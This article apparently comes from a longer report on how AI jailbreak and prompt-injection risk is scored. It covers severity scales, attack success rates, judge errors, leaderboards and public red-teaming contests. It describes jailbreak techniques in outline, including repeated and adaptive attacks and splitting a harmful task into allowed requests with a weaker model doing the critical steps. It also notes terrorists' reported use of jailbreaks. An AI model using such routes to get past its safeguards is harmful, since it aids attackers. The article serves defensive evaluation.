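A rising baseline can lower a jailbreak's score even as the overall danger grows. Suppose free models can do 40 of 100 hacking tasks this year and a jailbroken frontier model can do 90, a gain of 50. Next year the free models can do 85 and the jailbroken frontier model can still do 90. The gain has dropped to 5, so the jailbreak gets a lower score, but attackers without a jailbreak can now do more than twice as much. Similarly, if ten developers release models with the same dangerous ability, each can truthfully report that a jailbreak of its own model adds almost nothing.

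The low score is still correct for the decision the scale is meant to inform, because a developer that rushes to fix a jailbreak with a gain of 5 protects few people. But a government that wants to know how dangerous AI-assisted hacking has become needs the 85 and the 90, which CJS doesn't provide. Assessors could reduce the confusion by dating each rating and listing the tools they compared against, as Anthropic did when it named the eight models.

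The rating also depends on which attackers it considers. Anthropic reserves its top capability-gain score for jailbreaks that match or accelerate experts, because beginners with a little help are usually less dangerous than experts with a lot. But there are far more beginners. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to use jailbreaks for troubleshooting weapons and planning attacks. Modest help to many such people could add up to more harm than the capability-gain score reflects.

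### Who assigns the level

Developers generally grade the jailbreaks of their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to grade them low, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. One developer might barely care about a category that another treats as the most serious, and researchers often can't see the grading criteria. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. In his experience, the companies listen, but they dispute severity, set their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act.

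Researchers have incentives too, because a higher grade can bring a larger bounty and more attention. A developer that contests a grade is therefore sometimes right. Developers also have usage logs and versions of the model without safeguards, which help them judge what a jailbreak adds. But there is no way to settle the disagreement, whereas for ordinary software flaws NIST can publish its own CVSS rating beside the supplier's.

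The floor in CJS helps a little, because a developer can't lower a finding's rating once it has added up the axis scores. It can still score the axes low, and capability gain is the easiest one to dispute because a zero there ends the assessment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support CJS, but they want developers to publish criteria detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, and to let researchers appeal to such an expert. If a company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to sign off and the case would appear in published statistics. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports and notify every affected developer. It would be modeled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software flaws this way since 1988.

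Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies it rates, and suggests that OWASP's AIVSS project host it instead. The author is a founding member of AIVSS, so the recommendation isn't neutral. AIVSS also has no measure of gain over a baseline. The doubt about Anthropic's version applies to the Forum's too, since the Forum's members are the companies whose models people jailbreak.

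### From hacking to biology

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar scales for other catastrophic risks. Anthropic accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 from anyone, without a confidentiality agreement. Its program for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is closed. Accepted researchers sign a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic grades their findings against criteria they can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the Fable 5 suspension rather than to the size of the risks.

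The four questions make sense for biology, but the scoring would need changes. Anthropic could compare Fable 5 with eight other models because exploit code either works or doesn't, and a computer can check it safely. Nobody can responsibly test instructions for a pathogen by following them, so experts would have to score capability gain by reading the instructions and estimating how much they would help. An attacker would also still need materials and laboratory skill, so an impressive answer might leave him further from causing harm than working exploit code would.

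Breadth is harder to carry over to biology. A hacking technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, which is sensible because the owner can patch that vulnerability. A jailbreak that helps with only one pathogen would be just as narrow, but one pathogen could be enough for a catastrophe, and there may be no equivalent of a patch. An assessor could raise the level at their discretion, but a scale for biology shouldn't depend on someone remembering to do so. It could instead score breadth by how many steps toward a single weapon the jailbreak covers.

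## What an attack success rate estimates

Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks uses a technique's success rate only to judge how much work an attack takes. Developers often give the success rate as the main number when they describe the security of a whole system. But testers can count every success correctly and still get very different rates for the same system. Suppose two teams attack the same email assistant with the same 100 goals, such as making it forward a password. One team tries each goal once and achieves 5 of them, an attack success rate of 5%. The other tries each goal up to 50 times and achieves 60, a rate of 60%.

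### The quantity behind the rate

A pollster who asks 1,000 people how they will vote wants to know about the millions she didn't ask. Statisticians call her result an estimate, and the true figure for the whole electorate the estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues apply this distinction to attack tests. The rate is an estimate. Its estimand is the attack success probability, written α, which is the chance that attackers of a given kind achieve a goal. α has no definite value until somebody specifies three things:

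- The success criteria, s, define which responses count as a success for the attacker. They stand for the verdict of an ideal expert, not of whatever judge the testers use.
- The goal distribution, 𝒟, covers what attackers want and how often they want each thing.
- The conditions, C, cover the attackers' access, information, resources and methods.

Testers must also choose a rule for deciding, from the individual attempts, whether each goal was achieved. Chouldechova and colleagues call this aggregation. The rule may count a goal as achieved if at least one of 50 tries succeeds, or only if the first try does. The two teams attacking the email assistant differed only in this rule. The term "attack success rate" obscures the choice of rule because it suggests a share of attacks, while most published rates are shares of goals.

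A test can only approximate α. Testers replace the ideal expert with a judge, J, usually another model, and the goal distribution with a finite list of requests.

Under this account, a comparison of two rates is sound if it has conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that a difference between the two estimands would support the claim someone wants to make. Measurement validity means that each rate accurately measures its own estimand. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would lack conceptual coherence, however many patients it enrolled, and a trial that lost track of some deaths would lack measurement validity. A confidence interval would not show either problem, because it accounts only for random sampling error.

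A precise definition of an undesirable response doesn't guarantee that an attack success rate measures safety. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine testers who count any response containing the word "hibiscus" as undesirable. A judge could apply that definition perfectly, and the rate would have nothing to do with safety.

### One try against 392

If every attempt at a goal has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

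1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance that one attempt fails is (1 − p), and raising it to the power k gives the chance that all k attempts fail. If p is 1%, an attacker has a 10% chance of at least one success after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 98% after 392.

In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues tested two jailbreak methods, Generation Exploitation and Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), on Meta's model Llama 2. They reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31, respectively, and concluded that Generation Exploitation, their own method, was more effective. But Chouldechova and colleagues point out that Generation Exploitation had many more chances to succeed. For each request, it collected 8 answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the one most likely to count as a success. GCG took 500 steps to prepare its attack but then collected only one answer.

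The 0.89 therefore estimates how often the best of 392 answers succeeds, while the 0.31 estimates how often a single answer does. A method with a 1% chance of success per answer would also have beaten 0.31 if it had 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that also gives GCG 392 tries, using attacks from its 500 steps. Generation Exploitation might still have the higher success rate, but the published rates don't show whether it would.

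Repetition may account for most of a sophisticated jailbreak method's success. In 2024, Junjie Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods with plain requests, but they gave each method about 50 tries per request and sent each plain request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests to a small version of Llama 2 fifty times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% are only roughly comparable. Still, researchers who promote a new jailbreak method based on its best of 50 tries should first show that it succeeds more often than sending the plain request 50 times.

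Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these figures don't show how often current models comply with a repeated request. Comparing results from one try with results from 392 would be misleading for any model.

### Why the formula fails on averages

The formula holds for one goal with a fixed chance of success, but it gives wrong results when someone puts in an average over many goals. Suppose 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. The success rate is 20% after one try and still 20% after 49. If each of the 100 requests instead has a 20% chance on each try, the success rate after one try is again 20%, but after 49 tries nearly all the requests will have succeeded.

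Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in Llama 2. As they increased the randomness of its answers, the success rate on one try stayed near 0.2, except at the highest settings, while the rate for the best of 49 tries climbed. The extra randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave a small chance to others that had had almost none, and many of those succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

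Goals differ in difficulty for newer models too. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every goal had a 4.7% chance of success on every attempt, the formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The reported rates are lower, especially for a hundred attempts, so some goals must have been far harder than others.

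The figures fit well with a simple mixture in which 37% of the goals were impossible to achieve and each attempt at the others had a 7.5% chance of success, which would give rates of 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Other mixtures would fit too, including ones in which the hardest goals are achieved after a thousand attempts, so the fit doesn't show that 37% of the goals were safe.

The Opus 4.5 figures come from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which Anthropic used to test agents that work with tools. Anthropic tested coding separately, with an automated attacker called Shade. With extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it acts, 0.3% of single attempts against Opus 4.5 in coding succeeded, as did 10.0% of attackers who had 200 attempts. Without extended thinking, the rates were 0.7% and 17.5%.

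For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic published both the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. The table compares these results, and VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6, with the formula's predictions from the rate per attempt. All the rows are for models with extended thinking, and all but the first two are for models without added safeguards. Because the tests differ, the last two columns are comparable only within a row.

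| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts per goal | Goals achieved at least once | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, tool use | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, tool use | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 10.0% | 45% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | 100% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 13 of 40 (33%) | 67% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 1 of 14 (7%) | 66% |
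| Opus 5, browser use | 3.70% | 10 | 11 of 129 (9%) | 31% |

The computer-use test of Opus 5 is the clearest case of an average that doesn't describe any of the scenarios tested. The attacker made 2,800 attempts across 14 scenarios, and about 15 succeeded, an average of 0.54%. All the successes were in one scenario, where the chance of success was therefore about 7.5% per attempt. The 2,600 attempts in the other 13 scenarios all failed.

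This affects anyone who uses such a rate as p in the expected-loss formula. If 1,000 attempts a year on a company's agent are spread across situations as in the test, the company should expect about five successes. If its agent resembles the one weak scenario, or if attackers find that weakness and concentrate on it, the company should expect 75.

The choice between the two ways of counting can also change which system looks safer. In Anthropic's coding test, adding safeguards to Claude Mythos 5 reduced the share of successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41% but raised the number of scenarios with a success from 8 to 11. Differences this small may be due to chance, but a press release could truthfully report either the small drop in successful attempts or the rise of more than a third in scenarios with a success.

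In its browser tests of Opus 4.5, Anthropic used a third denominator, the number of attacks that the model encountered. Models navigate websites differently, and some never reach the page with the planted instruction. Against an attacker with 100 attempts per environment, Anthropic reported a rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. Attacks that a model misses because it browses badly don't lower its rate, which is right for judging the model's resistance. A company that wants to know how often its agent will be hijacked would need to include those missed attacks and count them as failed attacks.

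### Attackers who learn

The formula also assumes that the hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first, but an attacker who studies each failure may improve. Suppose the chance of success is 1% on the first attempt and rises by one percentage point each time, to 10% on the tenth. The attacker then has a 43% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, compared with 10% if the chance stayed at 1%.

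Learning therefore raises the real rate above the formula's prediction, while uneven difficulty lowers it. Uneven difficulty had the larger effect in the Claude tests, even against Shade, which uses its earlier results to refine its attacks. That may not hold against a more inventive attacker.

Adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model's answers, matter more as models get better at recognizing older attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful goals, using four families of automated attack. The models resisted most of the attacks. Fixed ways of disguising a request hardly ever worked, and most of the remaining successes came from adaptive attacks.

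However, "adaptive" can mean several things. In the computer-use test of Opus 5, Shade trained directly against the test scenarios. In the coding test, according to Anthropic, it trained on the same scenarios but against earlier models, and Gray Swan then used the result on Opus 5. The 0.56% for coding therefore estimates how often attacks carried over from earlier models succeed. An attacker who had practiced on Opus 5 itself might have done better.

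Anthropic argues that its tests favor the attacker in other ways. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and each extra attempt makes them more likely to be noticed. This is a fair point about a company's private agent, but it is weaker for a widely sold product, because attackers can buy the same product and practice on it without the victim seeing.

### The same model with a new set of attacks

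Anthropic retired Gray Swan's tool-use benchmark because recent Claude models were close to a perfect score. Its replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, tests whether planted instructions can make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as deleting data or sending money. The version Anthropic used for Opus 5 in July 2026 had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. By September, when Anthropic reported on Fable 5.1, the benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks.

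| Model and version of the benchmark | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, July version | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, September version | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5, September version | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| Fable 5.1, September version | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Opus 5's attack success rate after 15 attempts more than doubled between July and September, most likely because the September test used new attacks. For that test, Anthropic also switched on classifiers that pass some requests to the older Opus 4.8, but it found no sign that this made Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 easier to attack. Both figures for Opus 5 can be correct, since they estimate different quantities. Comparing Opus 5's July figure with Fable 5.1's September figure would suggest that Fable 5.1, the newer model, was twice as resistant, while the September figures for both suggest that it was almost five times as resistant.

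Opus 4.8 answered in 23% of the Fable 5.1 runs, so the Fable 5.1 rate describes a system of two models. The rate is also an average over very different uses. After 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface, 0.3% of the time in coding and never in tool use. The 4.1% rate is the relevant one for a buyer who wants an agent to operate desktop software.

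The simple formula does work for Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded in five of 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, so the formula predicts 0.7% after 10 attempts and 1.0% after 15, which are the rates Anthropic reported. When successes are this rare and attempts this few, the chance of at least one success is close to k times p, and differences between goals have had little effect on the result. Their effect might become visible after 200 attempts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor on November 9, so Fable 5.1 is no longer the latest model.

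### When the judge is wrong

Judges make two kinds of mistake. They miss real successes, and they raise false alarms. For tests that allow one attempt per goal, Chouldechova and colleagues give the effect on the rate as:

E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

E(ASR) is the average attack success rate that testers would measure over many repetitions of the test. α is the true probability that an attack succeeds. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge labels as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it labels as successes. A perfect judge has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, so E(ASR) equals α.

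In their example, attacks on two systems, A and B, really succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Yet system A scores 0.46 on average and system B scores 0.60. These figures imply the following error rates:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success probability (α) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Real successes the judge recognizes (TPR) | 0.76 | 0.90 |
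| Failures it counts as successes (FPR) | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Average measured rate | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 |

System B looks clearly more vulnerable, but only because the judge made different mistakes on the two systems. Using the same judge for both and checking its overall accuracy didn't prevent this.

In practice, the choice of judge can change which model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues scored the same jailbreak with two judges. A judge that followed fixed rules gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

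Testers can correct for the judge's mistakes if they know how often it makes them. Solving the equation for α gives (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR), which is 0.5 for both systems. To use this formula, people have to check a sample of the judge's verdicts separately for each system, which studies rarely do. They also need clear success criteria, or they will disagree about which verdicts are wrong.

False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. If attacks succeed 0.1% of the time and the judge wrongly flags 1% of failures as successes, the measured rate will be about 1.1%, 11 times too high. Repeated attempts make this worse. Suppose a system never gives a harmful answer, and testers count a goal as achieved if the judge flags any of 392 answers. If the judge wrongly flags each answer with a 1% chance, independently of the others, the measured success rate will be about 98%, the same as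 if each attempt had a 1% chance of really succeeding.

The Claude figures are less prone to this problem when software can check the outcome. In the browser tests of Opus 5, a program inside the test environment checked whether each injection worked. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic used the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. It missed almost no real successes but could mistake failed attacks for successes, so the published rates were more likely to be too high than too low.

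A program can check whether an agent sent money, but it can rarely check whether a chatbot's answer would help a criminal. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* had five models re-examine every answer that a first judge had flagged as a success, and required at least four to agree. This should remove many false alarms, but such a strict rule may also discard some real successes. It can't recover real successes that the first judge missed, because the five models saw only the flagged answers.

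### "Harmful" requests that harm nobody

The list of requests can be wrong too. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to break the usage policies of large AI companies. Even without a jailbreak, models complied with between 31% and 52% of them, and with over 80% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, which is a simpler explanation for these rates than that the models were very unsafe. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how adult websites charge their subscribers.

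They then compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's policy at the time. Complying would clearly have broken the policy for one request, was borderline for seven, and was clearly acceptable for two. Many asked only whether the model could do something, such as write campaign material, so a model could answer yes without writing any. A helpful answer to most of the ten may therefore have followed the policy, but Chu and colleagues had taken their success rates of over 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as a sign that the models were failing to follow OpenAI's rules.

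These classifications are judgments, and another reader might classify some of the seven borderline cases differently. But even if all seven were violations, the test would still penalize a model for acceptable answers to two of the ten requests. A developer could lower the attack success rate on such a test by making the model refuse harmless questions, which would make it less useful and no safer.

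Comparing categories within a test can also mislead. If a list has easy requests about adult content and hard ones about crime, a model will appear more vulnerable on adult content whatever its real weaknesses. If the requests instead came from what users actually ask, in the same proportions, the difference would show which kind of harmful answer the model gives more readily in use.

### Attacks that nobody tried

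A low attack success rate shows only that a system resisted the attacks in the test. Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist those and still be vulnerable to new ones.

Anthropic's own results show that a perfect score can quickly become uninformative. In the computer-use test, Opus 4.5 with extended thinking withstood all 200 attempts in every scenario, even without added safeguards. Anthropic then promised to develop stronger attacks. For the next Opus model, 4.6, the attack success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% in the same kind of environment. We can't tell from the rates alone whether the newer model was much weaker or the attacks were much better, but given Anthropic's promise, better attacks were probably part of the reason.

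The 1.0% for Fable 5.1 is similarly limited because it measures resistance to attacks that people designed for other models, while a determined attacker would design one for Fable 5.1. Gray Swan took the attacks from public competitions and kept those that worked against several models. Anthropic notes that models targeted in the competitions usually do worse on the benchmark, because contestants tailor their attacks to them. To keep the comparison fair, it reports only models that were not targets.

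### Red teaming without a rate

Red teaming began as a way to find a system's weaknesses by attacking it, so security testers could reply that most of this criticism misses the purpose of their work. One working attack proves that a weakness exists, and the developer can start on a fix without knowing whether the attack works 3% or 30% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this, calling such a finding an "existence proof" and limiting their argument to tests whose results people might use for comparisons.

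One outside test of Fable 5.1 shows the difference. The firm Trajectory Labs sent the model more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours, trying to make it produce working attacks on known software flaws. Anthropic reports that the testers found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, they got a complete attack by splitting the work into requests that Fable 5.1's policy allows and using a second, weaker model for the critical steps.

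Dividing 4 by 6,500 would give a success rate of 0.06%, but it is unclear what that figure estimates, because the testers chose each request based on earlier answers and did not draw the requests from a defined distribution of goals. The route they found is useful because Anthropic can now consider whether its safeguards should detect it. The failure to find a universal jailbreak is also useful, but it reflects only 74 hours of one team's ideas, and a different team might have found one with slightly more time.

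## When scores of different systems can be compared

Most people who look up a security score want to choose between two systems. A company choosing a model for its payment agent might find one figure from each of two leading developers. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported on October 7, 2026 that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust against indirect prompt injection, which is a failure rate of 2.87%. Anthropic's September rate for Claude Fable 5.1 was 0.1% for a single attempt. The first rate is almost 30 times the second, but that ratio alone doesn't show that Claude is almost 30 times as secure.

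The ratio means very little, because the two companies ran different tests. New attacks probably more than doubled Claude Opus 5's rate between July and September, and two companies' attacks may differ by much more than that. The type of attack matters too. OpenAI reported 99.99% for direct injection, so GPT-6 Sol failed 287 times as often on indirect injection.

### How two scores fail to match

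One score may describe a model alone and the other a product with filters. The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) ranks models by how reliably they refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. It tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally, without safety filters. This is fair for judging what a determined attacker can get, since anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without filters. But a bank that plans to add its own filters to an open-weight model can't rely on the comparison.

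Tasks and permissions also differ. VentureBeat noted that Anthropic's prompt injection rates for Claude Opus 4.8 varied by an order of magnitude across four settings, so a rival's single figure could look better or worse depending on which of the four rates it is compared with.

Attacks tuned to one system usually work less well on another. According to Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security*, 15–50% of attacks transfer between models. Suppose testers write 100 working attacks against one system and then try them on a second, equally weak system. The attack success rate would be 100% for the first and perhaps 30% for the second, only because the testers wrote the attacks against the first.

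When VentureBeat compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 reports, the main difference was how many attempts the attacker was allowed. Anthropic allowed its adaptive attacker up to 200 attempts, while OpenAI mostly reported results for single attempts. Single attempts resemble a phishing campaign, which tries millions of people once each, while repeated attempts resemble a state's hackers, who may try thousands of variations on one target.

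Scores also go out of date. Outside firms' attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 89% of the time at first, but the rate fell below 1% within two weeks of patching. The test can change too. When the security vendor CalypsoAI refreshed the attacks behind its security index, average scores dropped by 12.5%. In the index's August results, F5 Labs gave a new xAI model 45.20, down from 70.28 for its predecessor, Grok 4.3. A later edition, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranks Grok 4.7 third with 93.31.

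A single table row can contain several of these mismatches. VentureBeat's comparison has a row for success at one attempt in coding, with 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 5% for OpenAI's older o1, but no two of these figures are comparable. The 4.7% comes from Gray Swan's tool-use benchmark, while Anthropic's coding figure was 0.3%. The 89% comes from the outside firms' attacks before the patch, and the 5% comes from a test of whether o1 would write malicious code.

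### What it costs to jailbreak four models

FAR.AI avoided most of these problems by running the same attacks itself on four leading models in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) divided known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, such as a false persona or an encoding that disguises the request. They assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The requests asked for help in five fields: hacking, and chemical, biological, explosive, and radiological or nuclear weapons.

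A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one field. To save money, the team first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per field and then on 24 others, and ran the full set only if the jailbreak had worked on at least half of the requests both times.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
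|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Grok ranked as less secure than Gemini under both kinds of attack. But the ranking would have reversed if one team had tested Grok with random attacks and another had tested Gemini with the expert's jailbreaks. In that case, 6.3% of the attacks would have been universal on Grok and 46.2% on Gemini.

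The average cost is what FAR.AI spent on testing a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Gemini's average is 4.8 times Grok's, although FAR.AI found only 3.5 times as many jailbreaks in Grok. The rest of the gap is because Gemini cost more to test, about $5,000 against $3,700. A developer could therefore double its score by doubling its prices, which would matter to attackers but wouldn't improve the safeguards.

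After 1,000 failures, a statistician can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in every 1,000 such jailbreaks work. The $14,000 is FAR.AI's calculation of the cost of finding one that rare, not an estimate of what it would cost to break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If FAR.AI had tried twice as many jailbreaks and none had worked, the figure would have been about $28,000 for the same safeguards. The two models tie for first place, and the leaderboard can't show whether one is harder to break than the other.

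Timm and colleagues also modeled an attacker who saves money by screening each jailbreak on eight requests, confirming the survivors on about 100 and stopping at the first one that passes. Near-identical jailbreaks count for less under this method. The models ranked in the same order at every setting the team tried, although Grok's typical cost ranged from $120 to $925 under different screening rules.

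The order of the fields was less stable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's launch statement, calls hacking Grok's weakest field, at $24. But for the thrifty attacker, hacking costs $206, the most of the four fields in which Grok broke. In biology, the fifth field, neither the random nor the expert jailbreaks included a universal one for Grok 4.5, although the launch statement describes a $58 attack that extracted harmful information in every field.

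FAR.AI's automated judge missed 24% of real successes in a sample that people checked, so some jailbreaks may have gone uncounted. If it missed that share for every jailbreak, one would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% mark. The miss rates for Grok 4.3 and Gemini were nearly equal, so the misses probably don't change the order of those two developers. The sample contained no real successes against Claude or GPT models, so the miss rate for them is unknown.

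The leaderboard is useful for judging how easily strangers can get help with weapons or hacking from a public model. A regulator could use it to decide which developers to question first. It doesn't count narrow jailbreaks like the one behind Fable 5's suspension, and it leaves out adaptive attacks. FAR.AI also didn't check whether the answers were accurate or gave attackers anything new. It is of almost no use to someone buying a payment agent, because every test was a chat without tools or planted documents.

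### Letting the public attack

A competition run by Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute is closer to what that buyer needs. According to Gray Swan (2025), thousands of people spent a month in March and April 2025 attacking 22 models, whose names the organizers hid. Many of the models had simulated tools. Contestants competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to trigger 44 kinds of forbidden behavior, such as revealing a secret or misusing a tool.

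Contestants succeeded 62,000 times in 1.8 million chats. The success rate per chat ranged from 1.47% (about one in 68) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 6.49% (about one in 15) for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

For the most skilled contestants, this difference hardly mattered. There were 968 combinations of model and behavior, and the top five people each recorded 924 "unique breaks". If each break was a separate combination, each of them broke at least 95% of the combinations. The ranking is therefore more useful to a company whose attackers give up quickly than to one whose attackers are patient.

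Effort wasn't equal across models either, because contestants chose what to attack and some models were added late. OpenAI's o3 was in only 13,958 chats, against 118,905 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking. With sampling error alone, o3's rate could be anywhere from 2.2% to 2.8%, so it could easily have placed fourth or eighth instead of sixth. The overall rate also mixes direct chat attacks with indirect prompt injections, and only the injections matter much for an agent that reads invoices from strangers. Seven models stayed anonymous at their developers' request, so buyers can't use their scores.

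Later competitions used other rules. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, aiming to hijack the agent without its user noticing. No model withstood every attack. Because this competition defined success differently, its rates aren't comparable with those from 2025. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes helped analyze the results.

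In November 2026, another of these contests produced success rates from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. These rates are per attempt, not per chat, so the wider spread doesn't prove that models differ more in security than they did in 2025.

### Stricter rules

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, has tried to standardize jailbreak tests. Version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark reported a "Resilience Gap", the share of acceptable answers without an attack minus the share under attack. The gap isolates the effect of the attacks, but it can mislead a buyer. Suppose one chatbot gives acceptable answers 99% of the time normally and 80% under attack, and another does so 70% and 60% of the time. The second has the smaller gap, 10 points compared with 19, although the first is safer in both conditions.

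Version 0.7 is a scheme for sorting single-message jailbreaks by how they work, with each attack in exactly one category. It contains no scores, and MLCommons describes it as "not a Benchmark release". Two organizations that follow it could test the same mix of attacks and show an auditor what they had covered. MLCommons also recommends checking the judge separately on each family of attacks, because a judge with good overall accuracy can still be unreliable on some families.

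This work could eventually help people compare chatbots, but it won't help much with agents that attackers reach through documents or long conversations. MLCommons' related safety test has a similar limit. *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that the test uses artificial single prompts and that its results carry substantial uncertainty.

RobustBench, which Francesco Croce, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues launched in 2020, has stricter rules than any of these. It ranks image classifiers, programs that label pictures. In its best-known ranking, the attacker knows everything about the classifier and may change each color value in a small picture by at most 8 steps out of 255, which people hardly notice. Every classifier faces the same four automated attacks. An ordinary classifier that labels 95% of unaltered pictures correctly drops to 0% under these attacks.

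Strict testing was needed because published results were often overstated. When Croce and Matthias Hein ran those four attacks on about 50 published defenses, nearly all did worse than their inventors had reported. After that, researchers could compare defenses properly, but only on how well they resisted changes too small to notice. Someone who wants to fool a car's camera can put a visible sticker on a road sign. RobustBench also generally excluded defenses that rely on randomness, which a real product might use. First place was therefore weak evidence about which deployed system was safest.

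### Composite scores and their weights

Each of these tests measures either one kind of failure or several together. A composite score combines separate results using weights, and the choice of weights can determine which system scores better. Suppose testers attack two systems and count leaks and disruptions per 1,000 tasks, so a higher number is worse.

| | Leaks | Disruptions | Score with equal weights | Score with a weight of 0.7 on leaks |
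|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 2 | 8 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| System B | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

With equal weights, B is better. With a weight of 0.7 on leaks, A's score is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8, and A is better. The order changes when the weight on leaks passes 5/9, or about 0.56, which amounts to treating one leak as 1.25 times as bad as one disruption. A clinic would probably consider a leak of patient records much worse than that and should choose A. An ambulance dispatcher who can't afford an outage might choose B. The weights encode an intended use, and a publisher who sets them for everybody has assumed one use for everybody. (Averaging works here only because the figures are counts, not ordinal ratings.)

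Artificial Analysis gives refusals of harmful requests more weight than answers to harmless ones, because its index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. That weighting suits a public chatbot, but needless refusals may be the bigger problem for a drafting tool that only trusted employees use.

Rankings can also depend on the kind of average used. HiveTrace ranks filters for AI systems using the harmonic mean, which a single bad result pulls down sharply. A filter that passes 98% of safe content but catches only 60% of harmful content scores 74%, below a filter that gets 78% on both. An ordinary average would put the first filter ahead, by 79% to 78%.

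A publisher can also keep the results separate. The AI Risk Quadrant, a 2026 review of 100 agents, rates how many ways attackers can reach an agent, how much damage a hijacked agent can do, and how good its defenses are. A buyer can then focus on whichever of these its own setup doesn't already address. But readers still want one number. In the review, 11% of agents combine many ways in with strong defenses, which the headline of Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) misreports as only 11% surviving a hostile document. An agent with few ways in would fall outside that 11%, however safe it was.

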